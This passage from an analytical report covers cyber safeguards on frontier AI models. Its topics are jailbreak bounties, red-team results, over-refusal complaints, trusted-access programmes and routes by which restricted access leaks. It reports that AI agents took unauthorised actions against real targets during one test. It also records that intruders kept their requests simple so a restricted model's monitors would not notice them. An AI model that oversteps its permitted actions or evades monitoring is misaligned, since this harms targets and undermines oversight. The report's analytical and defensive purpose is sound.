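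| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier method, about five more seeking a universal one | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | The cyber classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No successes |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single requests answered |

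The safeguards resisted the automated attacker much better than those on earlier public models. Anthropic ran the same kind of attack on each model, so the drop from 57% to 5% can't be due to a change in the test. But the tasks were mostly simple, some as basic as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic says they don't represent real cyber operations. The company had not yet seen anyone get its production system to complete a more complex, realistic task.

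Opus 4.8 is a public model, so anyone who fails to get one of these simple tasks out of Fable 5 can try Opus, where the automated attacker succeeded more than half the time. Fable 5's safeguards therefore keep attackers from using the stronger model's extra skill, but simple hacking help remains publicly available.

Anthropic ran the public bounty with Gray Swan, a company that organises contests to break AI systems. The bounty drew 100,000 attempts, and its two successes both involved simpler tasks with legitimate uses. Anthropic estimates the total effort at around 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds per attempt. Many entries must therefore have been quick tries rather than serious campaigns, and the test may have been less demanding than the number of attempts suggests.

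Participants also had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks at scale, as a well-funded criminal group would. They attacked a substitute model, Opus 4.8, which was protected by the same classifier but a different probe, because a probe has to be trained on the model it monitors. Anthropic gives these limits in the system card. The main text of its launch post mentions the 1,000 hours but not the substitute model.

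The private bounty did use Fable 5, but Anthropic says the programme's short length and identity checks kept the number of attempts low. Two thousand failed submissions are good evidence that no easy jailbreak exists, but only weak evidence that an expert couldn't find one in a week.

The UK AI Security Institute's work comes closer to testing for that. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as exploitation. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The safeguards had held for the tasks that worry Anthropic most, but the institute was still making progress when Fable 5 launched.

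The institute called these results interim and warned that the time it took does not show how Fable 5 compares with other models. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Computer Weekly reported that, over several generations of models, the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that they found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks.

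The unnamed partner's perfect score looks less impressive beside the institute's results. Both tested the final launch safeguards with single questions. The partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public and none worked, while the institute developed its own and got answers within hours. A developer can train a classifier to recognise known attacks, so testing with them mainly confirms that it has done so. It is much better to have skilled people test the safeguards with new attacks they invent themselves.

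Trajectory Labs' browser exploit is the most serious narrow success in the table, because exploiting a flaw in Firefox is close to what Anthropic most wants to prevent. A specialist team needed five days just to adapt its method to the launch version. That fits Anthropic's more modest aim of making jailbreaks take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Whether Anthropic succeeds depends on how quickly it notices such attempts in real traffic, which none of these tests measured.

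Little later evidence is public. On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It added that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary of their view. The UK institute (AISI) had been modifying its attack to try to make it work on long tasks. As of 25 November 2026, its blog listed no later report on Fable 5's safeguards, so it isn't publicly known whether the modified attack worked.

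The institute may also contribute less to testing newer versions. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AI agents took unauthorised actions against real targets during one of the institute's own cyber tests, which was run with the developer's safeguards off. Most of those actions involved Mythos 5, and Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations. For the September models, it commissioned tests from two other organisations and automated testing from Gray Swan.

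Anthropic reported finding no "critical-severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, which is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak. On the draft scale Anthropic has proposed, severity depends on how many tasks a jailbreak unlocks, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and how easily attackers can find and use it. A broad jailbreak that only a few specialists could reproduce might therefore not count as critical.

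### OpenAI's figures for Astra

OpenAI has published less detail about its tests. It reports that on its own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

That 8.5% isn't comparable with the 5% for Fable 5, so the lower figure doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards are better. Anthropic counted completed tasks after long attacks, whereas OpenAI counted refusals, and a model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer. The companies also used different requests. OpenAI didn't say in its post on Astra how many requests it used or how much effort went into each, so even the comparison with Sol depends on trusting OpenAI's choice of test.

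OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, which suggests that much of it comes from Astra's weights. OpenAI's system-level classifiers may stop some of the requests that Astra still doesn't refuse. But trained refusals are harder to remove for trusted users than classifiers are, so a more robust public model can increase the need to train a separate model for specialists, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber.

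OpenAI says in Astra's system card that the greater robustness also holds over longer tasks, and that its internal and external jailbreak testing supports this. The company reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model, then attacks it with its latest automated red-teamers. Rerunning old attacks is a sensible minimum for any developer, because a change that fixes one weakness can reopen another.

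A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. In its safety overview, OpenAI claims that, across difficult requests in general, Astra handles unsafe ones better and refuses fewer harmless ones. For cybersecurity, however, OpenAI warned before launch that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intends, so it seems to have accepted more false positives there.

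### What defenders complained about

Defenders had been complaining about refusals since before Astra's release. Axios reported in August that many were getting high refusal rates from leading models across the industry. When Fable 5 launched, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had faced similar criticism over earlier models.

These complaints cover two problems. When Fable 5 hands over an ordinary debugging session, either the classifier has made a mistake or the request has fallen into the safety margin, and better training can fix that. When Fable 5 blocks an authorised penetration test, the classifier is working as Anthropic intends, so the tester's complaint is about the policy.

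Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, the blocked penetration test isn't a false positive, even if the client has signed a contract for it, so Anthropic could eliminate every false positive it counts without helping the tester.

Anthropic's main response on cybersecurity came in September, when *Made with Fable 5.1* promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change. Anthropic now lets the public model search for vulnerabilities, which ends the awkward attempt to separate easy flaws from hard ones. The 60% therefore combines better accuracy with a looser rule, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed.

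The engineer can now ask Fable 5.1 to find the flaw in her company's software, but requests for the exploit, for penetration testing, or for vulnerability scans of compiled programs still go to an Opus model. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyber work than Fable 5. Its classifiers still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, so people who want the strongest public model are interrupted the most.

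Zvi, who defended the launch settings, wanted Anthropic to cut fallbacks to 1% of sessions and then to 0.1%. The reductions Anthropic has announced don't show how close it is to those targets, because they are percentages of an earlier number of blocks in a single field. To show that, Anthropic would need to publish a new overall rate, ideally with separate figures for groups such as programmers, clinicians and security teams.

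OpenAI has promised to keep adjusting Astra's safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which can disrupt automated work. Astra also has a separate monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

For advanced work, OpenAI expands access through Daybreak, and Anthropic directs people to its own verification programmes. A defender who needs a working exploit has little reason to wait for a better public classifier, because both companies intend to keep blocking that request for anyone they haven't vetted.

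## Admitting users to the less restricted tier

To get an exploit for her own test machine, the engineer has to convince the model's developer that she does security work and that the machine is hers. Developers check such claims through trusted access programmes, which give verified users a tier that blocks fewer requests in a specific field. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April.

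OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that even an ordinary request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from an attacker, so OpenAI checks the person as well as the request.

| Programme | Who gets in | What they get | Numbers reported | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing (April) | Selected organisations that defend critical software | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 with the cyber blocks lifted | About 50 at launch, later about 150 | Merged into the Cyber Verification Program |
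| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security teams and, at the lowest level, individuals | Fewer cyber blocks on Opus and Sonnet, and since October on Mythos too | None | Open to applicants |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos with looser biology blocks | Only that the first participants have joined | Open to organisations |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber (February, widened in April) | Verified individuals and security teams | Fewer classifier blocks, and cyber-permissive models in the highest tiers | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams, as a goal | Supplies the access rules for Daybreak |
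| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue (August) | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the outside cyber guardrails | None | Open to applicants |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red (August) | Approved individuals and organisations doing advanced testing | Models trained for security work | None | Open, with GPT-6 Cyber going to selected customers first |
| OpenAI, life science access | Vetted organisations | More help with dual-use biology | None | By application |
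| Google, Fairwind | Vetted organisations and their approved teams | Google's strongest cyber models | None | Continues after Argon's public release |

The numbers are rough. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the first Mythos Preview group at about 40 organisations, while Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, gave about 50. OpenAI's "thousands" was its target in April, not the number of people it had admitted. A rejection rate would better show how strict the vetting is, but the announcements don't include one.

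### Who may apply

For six months Anthropic ran two cyber programmes side by side. Glasswing partners got Mythos by invitation, while security teams could apply to the Cyber Verification Program for fewer blocks on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) merged them on 6 October into one programme with three levels of access, all of which include Mythos. The current rules are in a help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

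| Level | Intended work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
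| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The engineer's request falls between the first two levels. If she needs only enough of an exploit to confirm the flaw, Defense Access may cover it. A full working exploit seems closer to the exploit development that Anthropic reserves for Red Team Access. Her employer could apply for Red Team Access, but she can't apply if she works alone.

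OpenAI lets individuals apply for both Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and reviews each request. This means a freelance penetration tester can apply for its specialised models, an option Anthropic doesn't offer.

Biology is more restricted at both companies. Anthropic promised access for selected researchers, but two months later, in August, it was still limiting biologists and chemists to Opus models and had only just enrolled the first participants in the new programme.

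OpenAI offers several routes to less restricted access for biology work, all for organisations, so a graduate student can't use any of them without an institution's backing. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its mainline models and directs institutions that need its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to a separate application. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

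### How developers check identity and purpose

Individuals who apply to Anthropic's programme describe their security work and need a passport or other physical photo ID. They may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks applicants to show that they already do this kind of work. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply evidence such as a redacted test report from the past 12 months. An in-house team must show that its company runs a serious security programme, for instance with an independent audit or a paid bug bounty at least a year old.

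Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. If an organisation applies for a high level of access but qualifies only for a lower one, it gets the lower level while the review continues.

Photo ID ties an account to a person. A certificate shows that the person has the skill to attack systems, but a criminal can have that skill too. A record of reported flaws is better evidence of good faith because the researcher reported the flaws instead of selling or using them. None of these checks shows what the person will attack later. In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't ask for the approvals themselves.

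OpenAI wants to rely on clear criteria that software can apply, and since February it has verified individuals automatically. It also asks organisations about their security capabilities and intended work. But it considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" too, which is hard to reduce to a rule. A town council that only wants to protect its own network will struggle to show this ability, which a large security vendor can do easily. OpenAI also says that a purchase alone can't guarantee access to its specialised models.

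In biology, OpenAI mainly assesses the applicant's institution. The research must fit the institution's mission, and the applicant promises to have ways to report misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees use of the programme. This suits biology because a dangerous project needs a laboratory as well as a model, and the people running the laboratory can see activity there that OpenAI can't.

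### Which blocks the developer lifts

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approving a user changes the model's response to two linked requests. The first was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Public GPT-5.5 either blocked the chat or offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on, and instructions.

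The second request was to run that exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive, built the attack and demonstrated it on a local test server. The prompt contained a web address but no evidence that the user was allowed to attack the site. Because the model can't verify that permission, OpenAI relies at this level on the user's promise and its own earlier vetting.

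Some requests remain blocked even for approved users. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI continued to block requests for credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage at every access level, along with anything the user openly says is malicious. A penetration tester may need to imitate some of these actions, so customers should check what is blocked before buying.

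A newly approved user may still get refusals. In most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator must switch on the access for a particular role or workspace, which is a separate area of the company's account. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers will still block some permitted work by mistake. The user should check the access settings before concluding that the model was trained to refuse.

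### Permission by field

Anthropic lifts blocks only in the field for which it vetted the user. A cyber partner who asks Mythos about engineering a biological virus still faces the biology safeguards, and a biologist in the life sciences programme still faces the cyber blocks. In June Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for researchers in the life sciences programme. By September it was offering them safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities", which suggests that some biology blocks remain.

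Separate permissions limit the damage when the vetting fails. Suppose a criminal obtains Defense Access with a real passport and a plausible story. He can get help with malware analysis but not with pathogens, where the worst outcome is much worse. If a single approval lifted every block, anyone who passed the easiest application, which Anthropic aims to decide in two days, would also get past the biology safeguards.

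Someone who wants both has to pass two reviews. If each review wrongly admitted one malicious applicant in 50 and the errors were independent, one in 2,500 would pass both. The actual share would be higher, because a convincing front company might fool both sets of reviewers.

The checks also fit the permission better this way. A penetration testing certificate is some evidence that a person needs exploits, but not that she needs help with toxins. The same reasoning supports splitting a field into levels. Anthropic asks less of applicants for Defense Access than of those who want to develop exploits, and it advises approved companies to give most of their security staff the lower level.

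Separate permissions do not limit harm within the permitted field. A ransomware group that obtains Red Team Access gets the help it wanted, even if the model still blocks biology requests. Honest users whose work crosses fields also have to apply more than once. For example, a team that tests the security of laboratory equipment could easily need both the security and biology permissions.

### Account security and stored data

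Approved users are attractive targets for thieves, so both companies make them protect their accounts. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to use hardware security keys, small devices that must be present at login. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to use login methods that resist phishing, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. It will extend the login requirement to Defense Access on 15 December 2026 and stop allowing API keys there. (An API key is a password that lets a program use the model, and it works for anyone who copies it.)

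Stored data matters more in a trusted tier than in a public one because the developer has switched off blocks that would have stopped harmful requests, so it depends more on spotting misuse afterwards. Anthropic's policy is to keep all Mythos-class traffic for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic says it logs every time a person views the data and does not train models on it.

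Many banks, hospitals and law firms have contracts that forbid suppliers to keep their data. In autumn 2026, Anthropic began rolling out a system for these customers called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, and automated checks look for misuse. By default, the customer carries out any human review.

This should work well against a rogue employee, since the employer has a strong reason to investigate. It works less well if the customer is malicious, because a front company would be reviewing its own attacks. Anthropic therefore has to vet these customers more carefully at the start, or keep enough of the automated warnings to act without the customer's help.

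Until the new system is generally available, organisations already exempt from data retention for Mythos or Fable can use the cyber programme for internal work without any retention. Everyone else must accept data retention. Anthropic can't yet arrange human review of automated warnings on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, so it admits only exempt organisations there.

OpenAI takes a similar approach to visibility. Trusted access does not include zero data retention, which means the developer stores none of a customer's requests or the model's answers. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit its permissive models under such arrangements, particularly on third-party platforms. OpenAI may know little about who sent a request through another company's product, why they sent it or what system it concerns.

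### Passing access to customers

Vetting a company doesn't cover its customers, so at the GPT-5.5 stage OpenAI banned approved users from reselling trusted access, building it into products or otherwise passing it to outsiders. It also told them to keep a separate workspace for internal security work, so that the blocks would still apply to requests from a public app.

The ban kept the set of users known, but it excluded outsourced security, which most small organisations rely on. OpenAI relaxed the ban in August, and Axios reported that companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks could now use the models in security products, managed services and customer work.

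Anthropic made a similar change the same month but limited what customers receive. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. A hospital that buys a scanner built on Mythos gets a list of suggested patches and cannot ask for an exploit.

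The Cyber Verification Program now applies this idea to companies that serve customers. Each service needs its own approval:

- In a managed service, the company's staff operate the model and review what the customer receives.
- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built for defence but can't direct the model or see its raw output. An earlier October version of Anthropic's rules did not yet allow these.
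- If customers can write their own prompts, Anthropic doesn't accept applications at all.

Giving users only finished outputs is safer than giving them open access, but it still carries some risk. An attacker could scan widely used open-source code as easily as its maintainers could, and use the report to locate serious flaws. He would still have to build the exploit himself or get it from another model. The public can already search for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, so the extra risk from a scanner depends on how much better Mythos is at finding them.

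### How a user loses access

Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving customers without approval is one ground for removal. If an organisation using Anthropic's API exceeds its seat limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces automatically lose that access until it is back within the limit. Administrators count towards the limit even if they never use the model, so making someone an administrator could put the organisation over the limit and interrupt its security team's work.

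OpenAI requires its biology customers to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It can suspend customers without a refund, demand more documents or add conditions. Customers must also cover certain legal costs if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. This liability gives universities a financial reason to monitor their researchers, though it may discourage small laboratories from applying.

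Withdrawing a user's access stops future requests but can't recover an exploit the user has already copied. Developers therefore need to detect misuse quickly, and the records they keep help only if someone examines them in time.

A wrongly suspended defender could lose a tool during an incident. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but its published rules don't describe an appeal for members it removes. A right to a quick human review would reduce that harm without forcing the company to restore access while it investigates.

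### A few known organisations or thousands of verified people

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed openly about how many people to admit. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and proposed to verify thousands of people. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters, according to Axios.

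Some of the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI came from how dangerous each company thought its own model was. Anthropic was restricting a model that was much better at building exploits than its public one. OpenAI was mostly loosening the guardrails on models that anyone could already use, though it too gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers at first.

Narrow admission disadvantages small defenders. A volunteer who maintains important open-source software is unlikely to be among 50 partners, though she can still benefit if a partner finds the flaws in her code. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of some partners and counts flaws whether or not they were fixed. The partners'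 work also helps only with software they examined, and a large bank is unlikely to check a small clinic's custom booking system.

Wide admission lets her apply for herself, but she still has to pay for the model and have time to use it. On Anthropic's cheapest paid plan, Mythos use costs extra. The companies offer some help, with OpenAI committing $10 million in credits for cyber defence and Anthropic $35 million for open-source security. But OpenAI's first named participants were mostly large American companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 organisations, eight of them big financial firms such as Citi and Goldman Sachs.

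Anthropic's approach makes it harder for foreign applicants to get access. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government on wider access. Under its October rules, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk of diversion and the risk that someone could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

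These concerns are reasonable, because an honest company may have to hand over an account if its government orders it to, and checking the director's passport won't reveal that risk. But the policy can exclude defenders because of where they live, including those who protect software that American companies also use. Offering them managed services and constrained products is better than refusing them all, since a foreign hospital can receive patches without anyone in its country controlling the model.

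Developers collect more personal information when they admit users widely. Thousands of people must submit identity documents and then let the developer monitor sensitive work, which could include details of unpatched flaws. Anthropic also required retention from its partners under narrow admission, but a large organisation is more able to get an exemption or store the records itself, options that an independent researcher on a personal plan doesn't have. A breach of the developer's records would also do more damage if they covered thousands of defenders and the weaknesses they were investigating.

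The most serious objection to wide admission is that identity is weak evidence of intent. Someone with a genuine passport may still intend harm, and a criminal can pay someone with a clean record to apply. Verification still deters people who fear prosecution, and it makes it harder for banned users to return under new names. It is much less of a deterrent to a state hacking unit, or to a gang in a country that won't arrest its members.

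Known organisations have reputations to lose, but individual employees use the model, and an organisation can't know its employees' intentions either. In an example with invented numbers, a wide programme gets 10,000 applicants, of whom 50 are malicious. Its checks stop 80% of the malicious applicants, so it admits 10 malicious users among 9,960. A narrow programme admits 50 organisations with 25 users each. If one in 1,000 of those users would misuse the model, the programme admits about one malicious user among 1,250.

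Bad users make up about 0.1% of both programmes. The narrow programme is safer only because it is smaller and so has far fewer of them, but it also helps about an eighth as many people. It would have an advantage beyond its size if the company running it selected more trustworthy users or detected misuse sooner. Anthropic's background checks and device controls might achieve that, but neither company has published figures that would let outsiders compare the rates.

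A developer should admit fewer people when a single malicious user could do more harm. If one such user could cause an irreversible disaster, admitting 10 is far worse than admitting one, so a small programme makes sense even if it excludes many honest people. For tasks such as malware analysis, where the model gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, excluding that many honest people does more harm than good.

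The companies have since moved towards this position. Anthropic offers Mythos to verified individuals for defensive work, which the Glasswing rules of April would not have allowed, and reserves its smallest access group for work involving attacks on critical systems. OpenAI still admits a wide range of users at its entry level and requires stronger checks for its specialised models.

OpenAI and Anthropic still differ over professionals who develop exploits and work alone. OpenAI will consider them for Daybreak Red, while Anthropic requires applicants to belong to an organisation. Anthropic's rule is fair in that an employer or a second tester might notice misuse that an identity check could not predict. But a two-person criminal firm can meet the requirement more easily than an honest freelancer can, so Anthropic should offer freelancers another way to qualify, such as a long public record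 of reported flaws combined with closer monitoring.

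## How less restricted access leaks, and how leaks are contained

Vetting decides who joins a trusted tier. It doesn't stop a thief from using a member's login, or a member from sharing what the model produces. The model can also do damage that no user intended, because the blocks that might have interrupted it are off. Apart from jailbreaks of the public tier, a developer has to plan for six ways in which the restriction can fail:

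| Route | What happens | Main control | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A thief logs in as an approved user | Hardware keys and other logins that are hard to copy | Logins from new places or devices, unexplained charges |
| Contractors and vendors | Someone at a supplier reaches a model their job doesn't require | Separate permission for each model and worker | A vendor's account using a model it has no work on |
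| Approved users | A vetted person attacks someone or sells access | Monitoring, contracts, limits on users | Targets outside the declared work, more use than the staff could produce |
| Outputs | An exploit or a list of flaws leaves the approved organisation | Limits on who sees it, fast repairs | Attackers use a flaw before its fix is out |
| The weights | An attacker copies the model itself | Security around the servers that hold it | Large unexplained data transfers, or no sign at all |
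| The model | An AI agent acts outside its task | Limits on network access, live monitoring | Traffic to systems that aren't part of the task |

The first three routes depend on accounts, which the developer can close, but closing an account doesn't stop people from using a copied exploit or stolen model weights.

### Stolen logins and the Storm-2139 network

The best-documented case of criminals reselling AI access involved ordinary customer accounts. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customer credentials exposed in public sources and used them to access accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services could do, then sold access along with instructions for producing forbidden content. The content buyers made included sexual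 images of celebrities without their consent.

Within the network, "creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted and sold them, often at several levels of service and price, and "users" generated the images. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, which let the company seize a website the network depended on. After the court papers became public in January, members started blaming one another. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to accuse fellow members.

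In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. One of the people who emailed the lawyers mentioned a service with more than 3,500 users, but that person was accusing others, and nobody has confirmed the number.

Microsoft says the lawsuit disrupted the network and deterred its members, based on how they reacted in the first weeks. It gives no figures on how much abuse continued, so the lasting effect is unclear.

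Storm-2139 had to get into an account and then defeat its guardrails. A thief who steals a login to a trusted tier can skip the second step, because the developer has already turned the guardrails off. That makes such a login worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one, which is a good reason for the hardware keys and phishing-resistant logins that OpenAI and Anthropic require. API keys are the weak point, since programmers sometimes leave them in public code. When a thief uses a stolen key, the customer usually pays, so an unexplained bill may be the first sign of theft, though a patient thief would keep the bill small.

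No similar resale operation involving a trusted tier seems to have come to light in 2026. The closest case is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody has reported any resale in that case.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

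Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* describes how the group got access, based on Bloomberg's account. The group met on Discord, a chat service, and used bots to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for traces of unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's source worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that supplies AI companies with people to train their models. With both, the group knew enough about how Anthropic named the online locations of its models to guess where the new one was.

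Anthropic confirmed much less than this:

| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Outsiders used the model | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. |
| They got in through a vendor's environment | Reported to Anthropic, which was investigating the claim |
| They had used it regularly since 7 April | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
| They guessed its address with help from the Mercor data | The group's account |
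| They meant no harm and ran no cyberattacks | The group's account |
| The intrusion did not reach Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic, at an early stage of its investigation |

A vendor environment is the set of systems an outside supplier uses for its work. Anthropic relies on a small number of such suppliers to help develop its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company told CBS on 22 April that it had not detected a breach outside the vendor environment. A day later, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg's report that the group still had access.

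In late April, VKTR, a technology news site, wrote that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities. No later findings from the investigation appear to be public.

If the reports are accurate, the contractor's login worked on a model the contractor had no reason to use. The server should have checked whether that account had permission for the model, even if the user knew the model's address, and new restricted models should be closed to every vendor account by default. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) fairly describes the incident as a failure of vendor security as much as of model governance, though Anthropic chose its vendors and decided what their accounts could open.

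The group was also hard to spot. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that its members asked only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. A monitor for harmful requests would have missed them. Anthropic would have needed to notice that a supplier's account was building websites on a restricted security model, which is suspicious even if the websites are harmless. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that the company learned of the problem from outside, though it may have had other warnings.

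David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Arithmetic supports his general point. If each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 200 people and about 86% with 2,000.

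But the intruders reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, not a Glasswing partner, so a shorter list of partners would not have kept them out. Lindner also said that if a Discord group could get in, China already had, but he offered no evidence of a second intrusion. The Discord group had help from someone inside a contractor, which a foreign intelligence service might or might not have had.

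### Approved users who misuse or resell access

An approved user can misuse the model without breaking in. For example, a vetted penetration tester might use it against a company that never hired him. His requests would look the same as they would in an authorised test, and the developer usually doesn't know which targets his clients have approved.

A developer could narrow this gap by asking testers, after the fact, to show written approval for a random sample of their targets. Honest testers already have these documents, so providing them would take little effort. A dishonest tester could forge them, but a phone call to the supposed client would expose the forgery. Asking for every approval in advance would be safer but could delay urgent jobs.

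Resale leaves different traces. A reseller's account may run at all hours, switch between unrelated projects, or handle more work than its registered users could produce. Anthropic's limit of 75 approved users for Red Team Access doesn't prevent resale by itself, because a reseller can pass many customers' requests through one user's account. The developer also has to monitor how much each user does.

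Monitoring is harder when the customer keeps the records. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one such system, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which relies on automated checks. A new kind of abuse may match none of the patterns those checks look for, and once Anthropic learns what to look for, it has no old conversations of its own to search.

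No approved user is publicly known to have misused or resold access to Glasswing, Daybreak or either of Anthropic's verification programmes. The companies have not published how many accounts they have suspended from these programmes, so outsiders can't tell whether misuse is rare or just unreported.

### Exploits and reports that leave the tier

Suppose the engineer's employer passes the review and she gets her exploit. Anyone who copies the file from her laptop can use it without an account or the skill to write an exploit. If her company sells the software, the exploit will work against every customer who hasn't installed the fix. The developer's records will show one legitimate request from an approved user.

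A list of flaws can be dangerous even without exploits. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* reports that it was unclear whether anyone could exploit the flaws immediately. A hostile intelligence service would still want the list, since it could develop the exploits itself. The many flaws that Glasswing partners found create the same problem on a larger scale, because each one has to stay secret until someone fixes it.

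Fixing the flaw quickly is the most effective control, because an exploit loses most of its value once users have installed the fix. Until then, the organisation can store its findings apart from its ordinary files and show them only to the people working on the fix. The engineer can also have the model write an exploit that displays a harmless message instead of opening a back door. A skilled attacker could adapt it, but a less skilled one might not be able to.

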